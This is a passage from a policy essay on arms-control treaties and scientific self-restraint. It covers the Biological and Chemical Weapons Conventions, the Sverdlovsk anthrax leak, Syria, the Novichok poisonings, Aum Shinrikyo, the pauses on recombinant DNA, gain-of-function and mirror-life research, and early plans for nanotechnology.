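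A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. Russia complained in 2022 about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, while the United States, Britain and France voted against it and the other ten Council members abstained.

Since 1987 members have also exchanged yearly reports on their laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants, but many do not take part. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2023) shows that only eight of the 18 members in the Middle East had reported in at least three of the previous five years. The unit dates from 2006 and had three staff until a conference in 2022 approved a fourth. It nearly closed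 in 2017 because members had not paid their dues, according to Arms Control Law's *CWC 20th anniversary* (2017).

### The Soviet program and the Sverdlovsk leak

At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons program. Leitenberg estimates that the program had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Many belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization, and others to the ministries of defense, health and agriculture. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order to prepare for war. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) estimates that the program employed 25,000 to 32,000 people at its peak.

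Outsiders got one good chance to discover the Soviet biological weapons program. In April 1979 people in the south of Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a leak from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city, but they could not send anyone to investigate. In 1988 Soviet physicians toured the United States with a detailed account of 96 cases and 64 deaths, all of which they attributed to meat or sick animals. Several American scientists who heard them thought the account plausible.

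A team that included some of those scientists began work in Sverdlovsk in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how the team instead reconstructed the outbreak from gravestones, pathologists' notes, interviews with relatives and a list of 68 dead that the Russian government used to compensate families. The team mapped where 66 patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty were in a narrow strip that ran about 4 km from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 km away.

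The spores must have escaped from the compound on Monday, April 2. Five victims who lived and worked outside the strip had attended military reserve classes inside it, starting that day. Between that morning and the first illnesses, the wind blew along the strip only on April 2, and it rarely blew that way for the rest of the month. Meselson and colleagues calculated that the cloud might have contained between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores.

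They confirmed 66 deaths. Three people on the compensation list had not had anthrax, and the autopsies added one unidentified man. The true number may be higher. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites witnesses who put it at about 105. It attributes the leak to workers who removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it.

President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, said in May 1992 that the KGB had admitted the military was responsible for the leak 13 years earlier. Defectors revealed the size of the wider program. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989, and FAS reports that he described it as ten times larger than Western intelligence had estimated.

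Even this did not end the program. Leitenberg finds that American and British leaders and officials raised it with the Soviet leadership as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and agreed to let American and British visitors into military sites, but Russian negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. Biopreparat's institutes opened up, largely because Western governments paid to convert them to civilian work. Russia now again denies that there was ever an offensive program, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

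Inspections might have helped the United States as well. In the years around Nixon's decision, American agencies used a double agent to feed the Soviet Union false claims that a secret American weapons program was continuing. Leitenberg concluded from interviews that the deception did not influence the Soviet decision to cheat. But a Soviet official who believed the claims could not have checked them, and the convention gave the United States no way to prove them false.

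### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol to add legally binding checks. By March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required members to declare their biodefense programs, their highest-security laboratories, certain vaccine plants and much of their work with dangerous pathogens. A new organization would have made short visits to randomly chosen declared sites, with about two weeks' notice. A member could also have requested an investigation of a suspicious outbreak or a suspect facility, even an undeclared one. A facility investigation would have needed approval from a majority of the organization's council.

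The United States rejected the text on July 25, 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put American biodefense work and companies' trade secrets at risk. These objections are compatible, though critics thought it odd to call a scheme both too weak and too intrusive. A visitor might learn how a company grows a valuable strain of bacteria without learning whether a government plans to use the same equipment for weapons.

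The American government may have had another reason. In September 2001, *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do it. Officials called both projects defensive. They may well have been, but the United States would have regarded similar work in Iraq as evidence of a weapons program.

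Iraq is the best evidence of what inspectors can find in biology. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors there had far greater powers than the protocol would have created. Iraq still denied for four years that it had produced biological weapons, and said its main plant, al-Hakam, made animal feed. Inspectors exposed the program by tracing imports, which showed that Iraq had bought about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria when its hospitals needed less than 200 kg a year. In July 1995, Iraq admitted producing biological agents, but it admitted putting them in weapons only after a senior official defected that August.

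Short visits with two weeks' notice would have been much less likely to catch a prepared government. If such visits had a 10 percent chance of exposing a violation, then under the deterrence formula the penalty would have to be more than nine times the prize. Mahley was probably right on this point. Investigations of outbreaks would have been more useful. Under the protocol, the United States could have demanded one at Sverdlovsk in 1980, when records, tissue samples and witnesses were fresh. The Soviet Union might have refused, but other states would have seen the refusal, which would have been a violation. When the United States rejected the protocol, nothing replaced it, because members work by consensus and did not go ahead alone.

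### The talks in 2026

Verification stayed largely off the agenda for two decades. In 2022 members set up a working group to recommend ways of strengthening the convention, including "possible legally binding measures". The Arms Control Association's *BWC Review Conference Dispatch* notes that a draft from the day before the conference ended would have started two permanent bodies at once, but the final version left them to the working group.

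The group hoped to finish by the end of 2025 but did not. That December, the members' annual meeting failed to adopt a program of work and dealt only with procedure. CBW Events (2025) reported that about a dozen delegations spoke and none explicitly supported Russia's position. Russia could still block agreement on its own because decisions required consensus.

In February 2026 delegates agreed that the next review conference, in 2027, should create another group to discuss compliance and verification, but they could not agree on its scope. The United States wanted to limit it to the ban on weapons and the duty to destroy them, while many others wanted it to cover more of the convention. By the end of August, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates had agreed or provisionally agreed on 93.5 percent of the report's text. That figure makes the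 talks look closer to success than they were, because the other 6.5 percent included the oldest disputes, and any member could still reject the whole report. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies export controls as one of the hardest disputes. Some states want easier access to biological materials and equipment, and others want to keep the right to refuse sales.

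Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The last session opened in Geneva on December 7. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates by video that the convention still had no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). An agreement would give the convention a science advisory body, a mechanism for technical cooperation and the new group on verification. Inspections would need a further agreement, and the review conference after next is not due until 2032.

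### A ban with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. It has 193 members. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed, and Israel has signed but not ratified. Its agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has about 500 staff in The Hague.

Each member declares any chemical weapons and weapons plants it has, then destroys them while inspectors watch. The convention also covers civilian industry, and sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. Schedule 1 contains agents such as sarin and mustard gas, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of these in total, for purposes such as medicine and testing protective equipment. Schedule 2 contains weapons ingredients with limited commercial uses. Schedule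 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Companies that handle more than set amounts must report them, and larger plants must admit inspectors. The general purpose criterion applies here too, so a new poison is illegal as a weapon even if it isn't on any list.

The OPCW (2024) budgeted about €33.9 million for verification and inspections in 2025, which pays for relatively few visits. In *Agenda 10(e): Administrative and Financial Matters*, India gives the usual number of industry inspections as 241 a year and objects to a plan for only 210 in 2026. Roughly 5,000 plants are open to inspection. If the OPCW chose among them at random, a given plant would have about a 39 percent chance of at least one visit in ten years at 241 inspections a year, and about 35 percent at 210. In practice,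 inspectors visit riskier plants more often.

Routine inspections cover only what members declare. For everything else, a member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and that state cannot refuse. This is the most intrusive right in any global arms treaty. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The inspected state may cover equipment or limit access to protect secrets, but it must then make a reasonable effort to address the suspicion another way.

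No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state that accuses another and finds nothing looks foolish or malicious, may reveal its intelligence sources, and can expect a challenge in return. Delay is also a risk, since the inspected state has up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive to let them into the site. Governments have preferred to ask questions. In October 2021, for example, 45 states formally questioned Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

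Deterrence depends partly on the chance of catching a hidden plant, which is the chance that a state requests an inspection multiplied by the chance that the inspectors then find the plant. If inspectors would succeed 80 percent of the time but states would request inspections in only 5 percent of cases, the overall chance is 4 percent. Better inspectors could raise it to 5 percent at most. The threat of inspection becomes less credible every year that nobody uses it, though some diplomats argue that the threat alone deters cheating.

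The convention's greatest success has been disarmament. Eight members declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 27,800, together 94 percent of the total. Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, South Korea and Syria declared the rest. Russia and the United States missed both the original 2007 deadline and an extension to 2012, mainly because burning or neutralizing old munitions without poisoning people nearby is slow and expensive. Russia finished in September 2017. The United States destroyed its last chemical rocket, at a depot in Kentucky, on July 7, 2023, which completed the destruction of all declared stockpiles. Munitions that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War fall under separate rules, and workers are still digging them up.

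### Syria and the Novichok poisonings

On August 21, 2013, Syrian government forces fired rockets filled with sarin into Ghouta, near Damascus, and killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American estimate. Syria was not then a member of the CWC. The United States threatened air strikes, Russia helped broker a deal, and within weeks Syria had joined the convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. By June 2014, ships had carried the declared chemicals out of the country, during a civil war.

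Syria had not declared everything. It kept using chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical that members may own but not use as a weapon. In April 2017, a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and a joint UN and OPCW team blamed the Syrian government. In the Security Council, Russia then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate.

In June 2018 CWC members got around the veto by voting, 82 to 24, to let the OPCW name those responsible for attacks. The BWC's members could not have done this, because any one of them can block a decision. The OPCW's new team found that both Syrian government forces and Islamic State had used chemical weapons (CBW Magazine, 2025). The strongest penalty CWC members imposed was suspending Syria's voting rights in the OPCW in 2021. American, British and French air strikes hurt the government more, but did not reliably stop the attacks either. After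 rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government invited inspectors in. Assad had declared 27 sites, but the OPCW suspected that more than 100 might have had some connection to the weapons program.

Russia's case exposed a different gap, which is that a state may not declare all its weapons. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared arsenal. Less than six months later, Russian agents in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had secretly developed. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after her partner found the perfume bottle that had held the poison. The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from another Novichok in August 2020. Russia denies responsibility for both attacks.

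OPCW laboratories confirmed which poison was used in each case, and in 2019 members added Novichoks to Schedule 1. Inspections could not realistically have found the poison beforehand, because the convention's accounting works for the tonnes an army needs but not for the few grams an assassin needs. Accurate identification still makes denial less convincing and helps governments coordinate sanctions. More than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats after Salisbury, but this evidently did not deter Russia, since the attack on Navalny came two years later.

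### Why only one ban has inspectors

The two bans differ on most of the questions that decide whether a technology can be controlled.

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who could make them | States, and possibly small skilled groups | States for military quantities; small groups for single attacks |
| Scarce input | Almost none; dangerous strains and expertise come closest | Certain precursor chemicals, though many have civilian uses |
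| Can outsiders see a violation? | Rarely, without a defector or an accident | Often, for large stockpiles and for use; rarely, for small amounts |
| Who can enforce the ban | The Security Council, subject to veto | The members by vote, for limited penalties; otherwise the Security Council |
| Time from warning to rule | 50 years from the 1925 ban on use to the ban on possession; no verification yet | 82 years from the first large gas attack, in 1915, to a verified ban |

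Part of the explanation is that governments saw more military value in chemical weapons than in biological ones. Germ weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side. Governments that thought them nearly useless saw little need to pay for inspections, and the United States signed the BWC after giving up its own. Chemical weapons had killed tens of thousands of soldiers, and both superpowers kept large stocks of them. Neither would destroy its stocks without seeing the other do the same. By the late 1980s, though, troops had good protective clothing and precision weapons could do most of the same jobs, so each was willing to give up its chemical weapons if the other did. For a ban with inspections to work, a weapon probably has to be useful enough that states want to check on each other, but not so useful that they refuse to give it up. The Soviet biological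 weapons program shows the danger of assuming that all governments value a weapon equally.

Production also looks different. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, which means large purchases of unusual ingredients, corrosion-resistant equipment and toxic waste. Germs multiply. A bacterium that divides every 30 minutes goes through 40 divisions in 20 hours, and

2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion.

Nuclear inspectors can check whether 8 kg of plutonium is missing, but no similar threshold makes sense for a living agent that can be regrown from a single vial. A government can keep a seed stock in a freezer, own an ordinary vaccine plant and start production only when it wants weapons. The Soviet Union's reserve plants worked this way.

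Chemical and drug companies took opposite sides on inspections. American chemical manufacturers helped design the CWC's inspections and hosted trial runs. They were already heavily regulated, wanted to distance themselves from poison gas, and later risked losing trade if the United States stayed outside the convention, which restricts sales to non-members. Drug companies lobbied against routine visits under the BWC protocol. A biotechnology firm's most valuable asset may be a microbe that a visitor could carry away on a sleeve, while a chemical firm can usually hide a trade secret by covering a control panel.

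Timing also mattered. The Soviet Union rejected on-site inspection in 1972 and accepted it in the late 1980s, so the BWC could hardly have included inspectors when it was written. This explains the treaty's original weakness but not the failure of 2001, when on-site inspection had become normal and the CWC was already in force. The dual-use character of biology better explains that failure. Inspectors can often tell whether a chemical plant is making sarin by taking a sample, but finding anthrax in a laboratory that studies anthrax doesn't show whether the work is for weapons. Inspectors would have to judge intent, which the American board of 1946 thought hopeless for reactors.

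Few states seem to have built biological arsenals in the past half century, and CBW Events gives the BWC much of the credit. But the weapons' drawbacks would have produced some of this restraint without a treaty, and Sverdlovsk shows that a large program can stay hidden for a long time.

### What treaties between states leave out

On March 20, 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, punctured bags of sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. They killed 14 people, including one who died of the effects 25 years later, and injured thousands. The cult had already killed eight people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994. It had chemists, a great deal of money and a three-story plant, Satyan 7, designed to make sarin by the tonne.

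Japan had been a member of the BWC since 1982 and had signed the CWC, which was not yet in force. Even if it had been, its inspectors would probably not have found Satyan 7, Aum Shinrikyo's sarin plant, because they visit plants that governments declare, and the Japanese government did not know what the building was for. In late 1994 the police found chemical traces of sarin near the cult's compound, but they were wary of acting against a religious organization, and no Japanese law yet made it a crime to produce sarin. They planned a raid for March 22, 1995, but the cult released sarin in the Tokyo subway on March 20. Parliament banned the production and possession of sarin the following month.

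Aum also tried biological weapons and failed. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but it had used a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. The sarin it used in Tokyo was only about 30 percent pure. Lack of skill was therefore a barrier even for a rich group with scientists, and more so in biology than in chemistry. It is a weaker barrier for insiders. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in the fall of 2001. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefense laboratory, had sent them, but he killed himself before any trial.

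Guterres warned in his December 2026 message that AI and biotechnology are making the means to develop biological weapons easier to obtain. If these technologies supply the knowledge that Aum lacked, Bostrom's scenario of mass destruction by small groups becomes more realistic. A treaty binds governments, so it can reach such groups only through national laws, which both conventions require members to pass. In 2004, after the discovery of A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network, the Security Council's Resolution 1540 extended this duty to every state, but each government still decides how thoroughly to watch its own laboratories and suppliers.

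## Scientists who paused their own research

Treaties apply to a laboratory only through its government, and a government usually learns of a new kind of experiment after the scientists who thought of it. Because they feared an epidemic, biologists have held back three kinds of work: recombinant DNA in 1974, altered influenza viruses in 2012 and, since 2024, bacteria made of mirror-image molecules.

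### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to insert DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumors in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, phoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people. Berg could not rule out that they would spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment. Two years later other researchers found an easy way to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Many laboratories could soon make this recombinant DNA.

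Berg and ten colleagues published the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* in *Science* in July 1974. It asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until an international conference could assess the danger. Time's *Doomsday* describes these as experiments with animal tumor viruses and experiments that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the moratorium was "universally observed". That can only be true of open research, because in the same years the Soviet biological weapons program began engineering bacteria to resist antibiotics, and nobody outside the program could check what it was doing.

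About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975. Most wanted to resume their research but disagreed about precautions. Lawyers' warnings about who would be liable for an accident helped them reach agreement. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out what they agreed. Most experiments could proceed behind barriers matched to their estimated risk. The barriers would be strictest at first and change as knowledge improved. A few experiments, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, were too risky for any existing laboratory.

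Some of the barriers were physical, ranging from ordinary lab benches to sealed rooms with airlocks, and others were biological, meaning bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued detailed guidelines for both in June 1976. For one class of weakened bacteria, no more than one cell in 100 million could preserve the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. A milliliter of dense culture holds about a billion cells, so at that rate a one-milliliter spill would leave about ten such cells and a ten-liter spill about 100,000. This helps explain why riskier experiments needed both kinds of barrier and why the guidelines restricted large cultures.

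The guidelines bound institutions that took NIH money, and other federal agencies soon adopted them. An institution that broke them could lose its grants. A company without grants could ignore them, though most firms said they complied. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have covered everyone, but passed none. But the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, then made the guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, including private ones.

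The national rule still applies only to institutions that NIH supports. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines after nearly 50 years with a policy that would also cover natural pathogens and toxins. But comparing the two texts, NIH (2026) describes both as conditions of its awards, so the new policy would have the same limit.

NIH began relaxing the guidelines within three years, mainly because of new evidence, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. At a 1977 workshop, infectious disease specialists, few of whom had been at Asilomar, concluded that inserting DNA could not turn the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic germ. NIH scientists then tested the original fear by putting DNA from a mouse virus into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice, which almost never became infected. Money also mattered, because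 companies had begun making human insulin in bacteria and American scientists worried about losing ground to countries with looser rules.

### Viruses made more contagious

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. Two NIH-funded groups wanted to know whether it could start to spread easily. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam tested this in ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do. The group gave the virus three mutations and passed it from ferret to ferret ten times. It then spread through the air between cages, with as few as five mutations. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin got a similar result by putting a mutated H5N1 surface protein on the virus that had caused the 2009 pandemic.

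Nobody had reviewed the danger in any depth before the work began, so the argument started when the groups tried to publish. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out the methods, then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in full in 2012. In January of that year, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would pause such work for 60 days. They extended the pause to a year while governments wrote rules.

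Accidents in 2014 renewed the worry. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and another of its laboratories shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. In October the government stopped funding new "gain-of-function" research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious. It asked researchers who already had grants to pause voluntarily.

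Experts disagreed about the risk. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory working for one year on a deadly, contagious flu virus had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied that his own laboratory would start one less than once in 33 billion years. Even their lower estimate is more than three million times his. Accidents in such laboratories are too rare, and too poorly reported, to show whose estimate is closer.

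Funding resumed in December 2017 under a new process in which a panel at the health department reviewed proposals for research likely to create a pandemic pathogen. The panel saw only the proposals that funding agencies sent it, and by 2023 it had reviewed just three projects. In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy, to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before that date, President Trump ordered a replacement within 120 days and suspended funding for dangerous projects in the meantime, but the replacement took 441 days.

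The new policy, which the United States Government (2026) adopted on July 20, bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society by making a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as spreading more easily, resisting treatment or infecting new hosts. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a change from listing pathogens to judging consequences. The new approach covers agents that a list would miss, but it is harder to apply and leaves scientists less certain what is forbidden.

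Even supporters of tighter control have complained about this. Lipsitch thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks it will discourage infectious disease research in general. Agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025, and about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an official of the American Society for Microbiology says the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting work that helps detect and treat disease.

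Scientists must declare in writing whether a proposal meets the definition of dangerous research. A review body may audit up to 25 percent of the negative declarations, and violators can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. If audits always exposed false declarations, a 25 percent audit rate would deter anyone who stood to lose more than three times what the forbidden experiment was worth to them. Five years without grants would ruin most academic laboratories, so the penalty is probably large enough for them. Companies that take no federal money file no declarations and have no grants to lose.

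According to the policy's first footnote, stopping all such research would take a new law. Until Congress passes one, the government can only "strongly encourage" institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures. Universities that take federal money must report dangerous work even when someone else pays for it.

Two experiments show what oversight can miss when it covers only government-funded research. In 2018 a team at the University of Alberta reported that it had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA that cost about $100,000. An American drug company had paid for the work. In 2022 researchers at Boston University combined the spike protein of the Omicron coronavirus with an early strain. The hybrid killed eight of ten mice, compared with all of the mice given the early strain alone. When NIH asked why the researchers had not consulted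 it, the university said it had paid for the experiments itself.

### Mirror life

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. Chemists can already make mirror-image versions of some of these molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of mirror-image molecules and could reproduce.

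In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries warned in *Science* that nobody should make a mirror bacterium. Several of them had earlier worked toward making one (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). They also helped write a 300-page technical report. McCarty and Moorhouse's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* summarizes the report's claims that mirror bacteria could spread around the world, fatally infect people and drive some plants and animals to extinction.

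Immune cells detect bacteria with receptors that fit particular bacterial molecules, and many mirror molecules would not fit. Immune cells also normally swallow bacteria, cut their proteins into fragments and show the fragments to T cells, which direct the slower part of the immune response and help to produce most antibodies. Human enzymes can hardly cut mirror proteins, so T cells might never respond to a mirror bacterium, even if immune cells swallowed it. An infected person could resemble a patient with a severe immune deficiency, whom even common soil bacteria can kill.

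Mirror bacteria might also escape what keeps other bacteria in check outdoors. The viruses that infect bacteria could not copy themselves inside a mirror cell, and the single-celled predators that eat bacteria might get little nourishment from one. Most food would have the wrong handedness, so mirror bacteria would probably grow slowly, but some nutrients have no handedness at all. Slow growth is enough if few cells die. Suppose, for illustration, that a mirror bacterium divided only every ten days and nothing killed it. In a year, one cell would become

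2³⁶·⁵ ≈ 97 billion,

as long as the food lasted.

The same symmetry gives some reasons for hope. Chemists have made mirror versions of several natural peptides that kill bacteria by puncturing their membranes, and these mirror versions kill ordinary bacteria about as well as the originals do. By symmetry, the natural peptides, some of which the human body makes, should kill mirror bacteria. So should ciprofloxacin, a common antibiotic whose molecule is its own mirror image. Drugs could save some patients, but nobody could use them to clear mirror bacteria from a forest or an ocean.

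The danger from mirror bacteria would therefore depend on how these effects add up. At a workshop in September 2025, described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), speakers disagreed about how the immune system would respond and whether the organisms could survive in nature. One said that significant evidence for judging the threat was missing. Researchers could reduce the uncertainty by testing mirror proteins in animals, but they could settle the question only by creating a living mirror bacterium, and by then it would be too late to decide against making one.

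The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* reports that a mirror organism is widely expected to be at least a decade away, and many estimates run from 10 to 30 years. The cell biologist Stuart Newman expects one in about five, according to the campaign group GMWatch. Chemists have already built mirror enzymes that copy mirror DNA. A likely next step is a mirror ribosome, the molecular machine that assembles proteins, which would make mirror proteins far cheaper to produce. Researchers would still have to assemble a living cell from its parts, which workshop participants considered a major challenge with molecules of either handedness.

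Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the workshop, suggested that the mirror ribosome might be the place to stop. But a mirror ribosome would also make mirror drugs cheaper, a benefit that a ban would give up, and large obstacles might remain between making a ribosome and making a cell. The UK Government's *Mirror life* (2025), a note on an expert discussion, cautions that banning all mirror research could end useful work on medicines and materials. Gérard Escher, an adviser at a Geneva science diplomacy foundation, argued for a few narrow red lines instead of a sweeping framework, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026).

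Institutions responded quickly for a technology that does not exist. Germany's biosafety committee examined the warning in 2025 and supported its main findings. The Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have ruled out funding attempts to build mirror organisms, according to the news site ECOticias. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium on mirror cells, and in March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible. The American policy of July 2026 went furthest, because it classifies creating mirror organisms as dangerous research and denies it federal funding. As of September, no government had passed a law against creating them.

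A funding ban in one country leaves other countries free to continue the research. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* recommends that the United States work with China from the start, because the materials and skills are available around the world and an exclusive bloc could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids making mirror bacteria as weapons, but it has no inspectors.

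### Why the scientists held back

| | Recombinant DNA | More dangerous viruses | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do it | Many molecular biology laboratories | Specialized virus laboratories | Nobody yet |
| Scarce input | Grants | Grants, secure laboratories and virus samples | Grants and long mirror molecules |
| Can outsiders see a violation? | Mostly through publications | Mostly through publications, after the work is done | Perhaps, through publications and orders for mirror ingredients |
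| Who can enforce the rule | Funders, and a few local governments | Funders | Funders |
| Time from warning to rule | 2 years from the letter to the guidelines | 6 years from the ferret studies to regular review, 15 to the funding ban | 19 months to an American funding ban; no law yet |

In all three cases, a small number of people could speak for most of the field. Researchers read the same journals and applied to the same funders, who could cut off anyone who ignored the rules. Academic science also has an unusual safeguard because researchers get credit for a discovery only by publishing it. A biologist who broke the 1974 moratorium would have had to reveal the violation to get credit for the work. Publication therefore partly served the purpose of inspections, but it does nothing against a weapons program or a company that keeps its results secret.

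The scientists also had little to lose by waiting. The pause on recombinant DNA lasted about seven months, and Genentech, the first company built on the technique, was not founded until 1976. Mirror bacteria have few known uses, and The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists behind the warning believe nobody is now trying to make them. Louis Nemzer, a biophysicist whom GMWatch quotes, called the warning "a costless way of appearing tough on biosafety". His suspicion about motives is unproven, but he has a point that the scientists gave up little. An AI company that paused alone would have to give up a product, which is much harder than giving up something nobody is building. Flu researchers had more to lose, since the disputed experiments were central to their work, and they resumed after a year.

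Military rivalry played no part in the open research, but it did exist elsewhere in biology. The Soviet program ignored the recombinant DNA moratorium and lost nothing by doing so. The scientists who observed the moratorium never knew that the Soviet program was ignoring it.

One person can also break a consensus. In 2015 the organizers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to create babies from edited embryos until safety and public agreement were much better established. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had created such babies. A Chinese court sent him to prison, but the children had already been born. Punishment would remedy even less if someone created a self-copying organism, because the organism could keep spreading.

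The pause in recombinant DNA research, the usual example of successful self-restraint, is weak evidence about dangerous technologies because the feared epidemic was probably never possible. A safe record under strict rules could mean either that the rules worked or that there was nothing to contain. After NIH relaxed the rules, laboratories around the world did vastly more experiments with far fewer precautions and no epidemic followed, which favors the second explanation. Asilomar does show that scientists can pause under uncertainty and loosen rules as they learn, but it doesn't show whether near-universal compliance is enough when a single failure would be a disaster.

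Flu is a harder case, because an escaped flu virus can spread. In 1977 an H1N1 strain that had been absent for about 20 years reappeared and went around the world. Because it was almost identical to strains from around 1950, many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

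## Plans to control molecular nanotechnology, which has not arrived

Molecular nanotechnology would manufacture objects by putting atoms or small molecules exactly where a design calls for them. The physicist Richard Feynman suggested building this way in 1959, and the engineer Eric Drexler made the idea famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler imagined "assemblers", microscopic machines that could build almost anything, including more assemblers. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium either, but biologists can predict some of its behavior from ordinary bacteria. People who planned for molecular nanotechnology had less evidence to work from, because scientists disagreed about whether assemblers could work.

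A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so a single machine placing a million atoms a second would need about 1.6 billion years to make one gram. Trillions of machines could do useful work, but the first ones would have to build the rest by copying themselves.

The best-known fear was an accident called "gray goo", in which assemblers escaped, fed on living things and kept copying themselves. A more lasting fear was that someone would use the technology to make weapons cheaply and in secret. Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, mention aerospace weapons, vast surveillance networks and microscopic devices for attacking people. They also cite a calculation by Drexler that a tabletop factory could duplicate itself in an hour. At that rate, one factory would become

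2³³ ≈ 8.6 billion

in 33 hours, more than one for every person alive. Shortages of energy and materials would slow this down, but a government that found an illegal factory might still have only days to respond.

### A lead for the democracies

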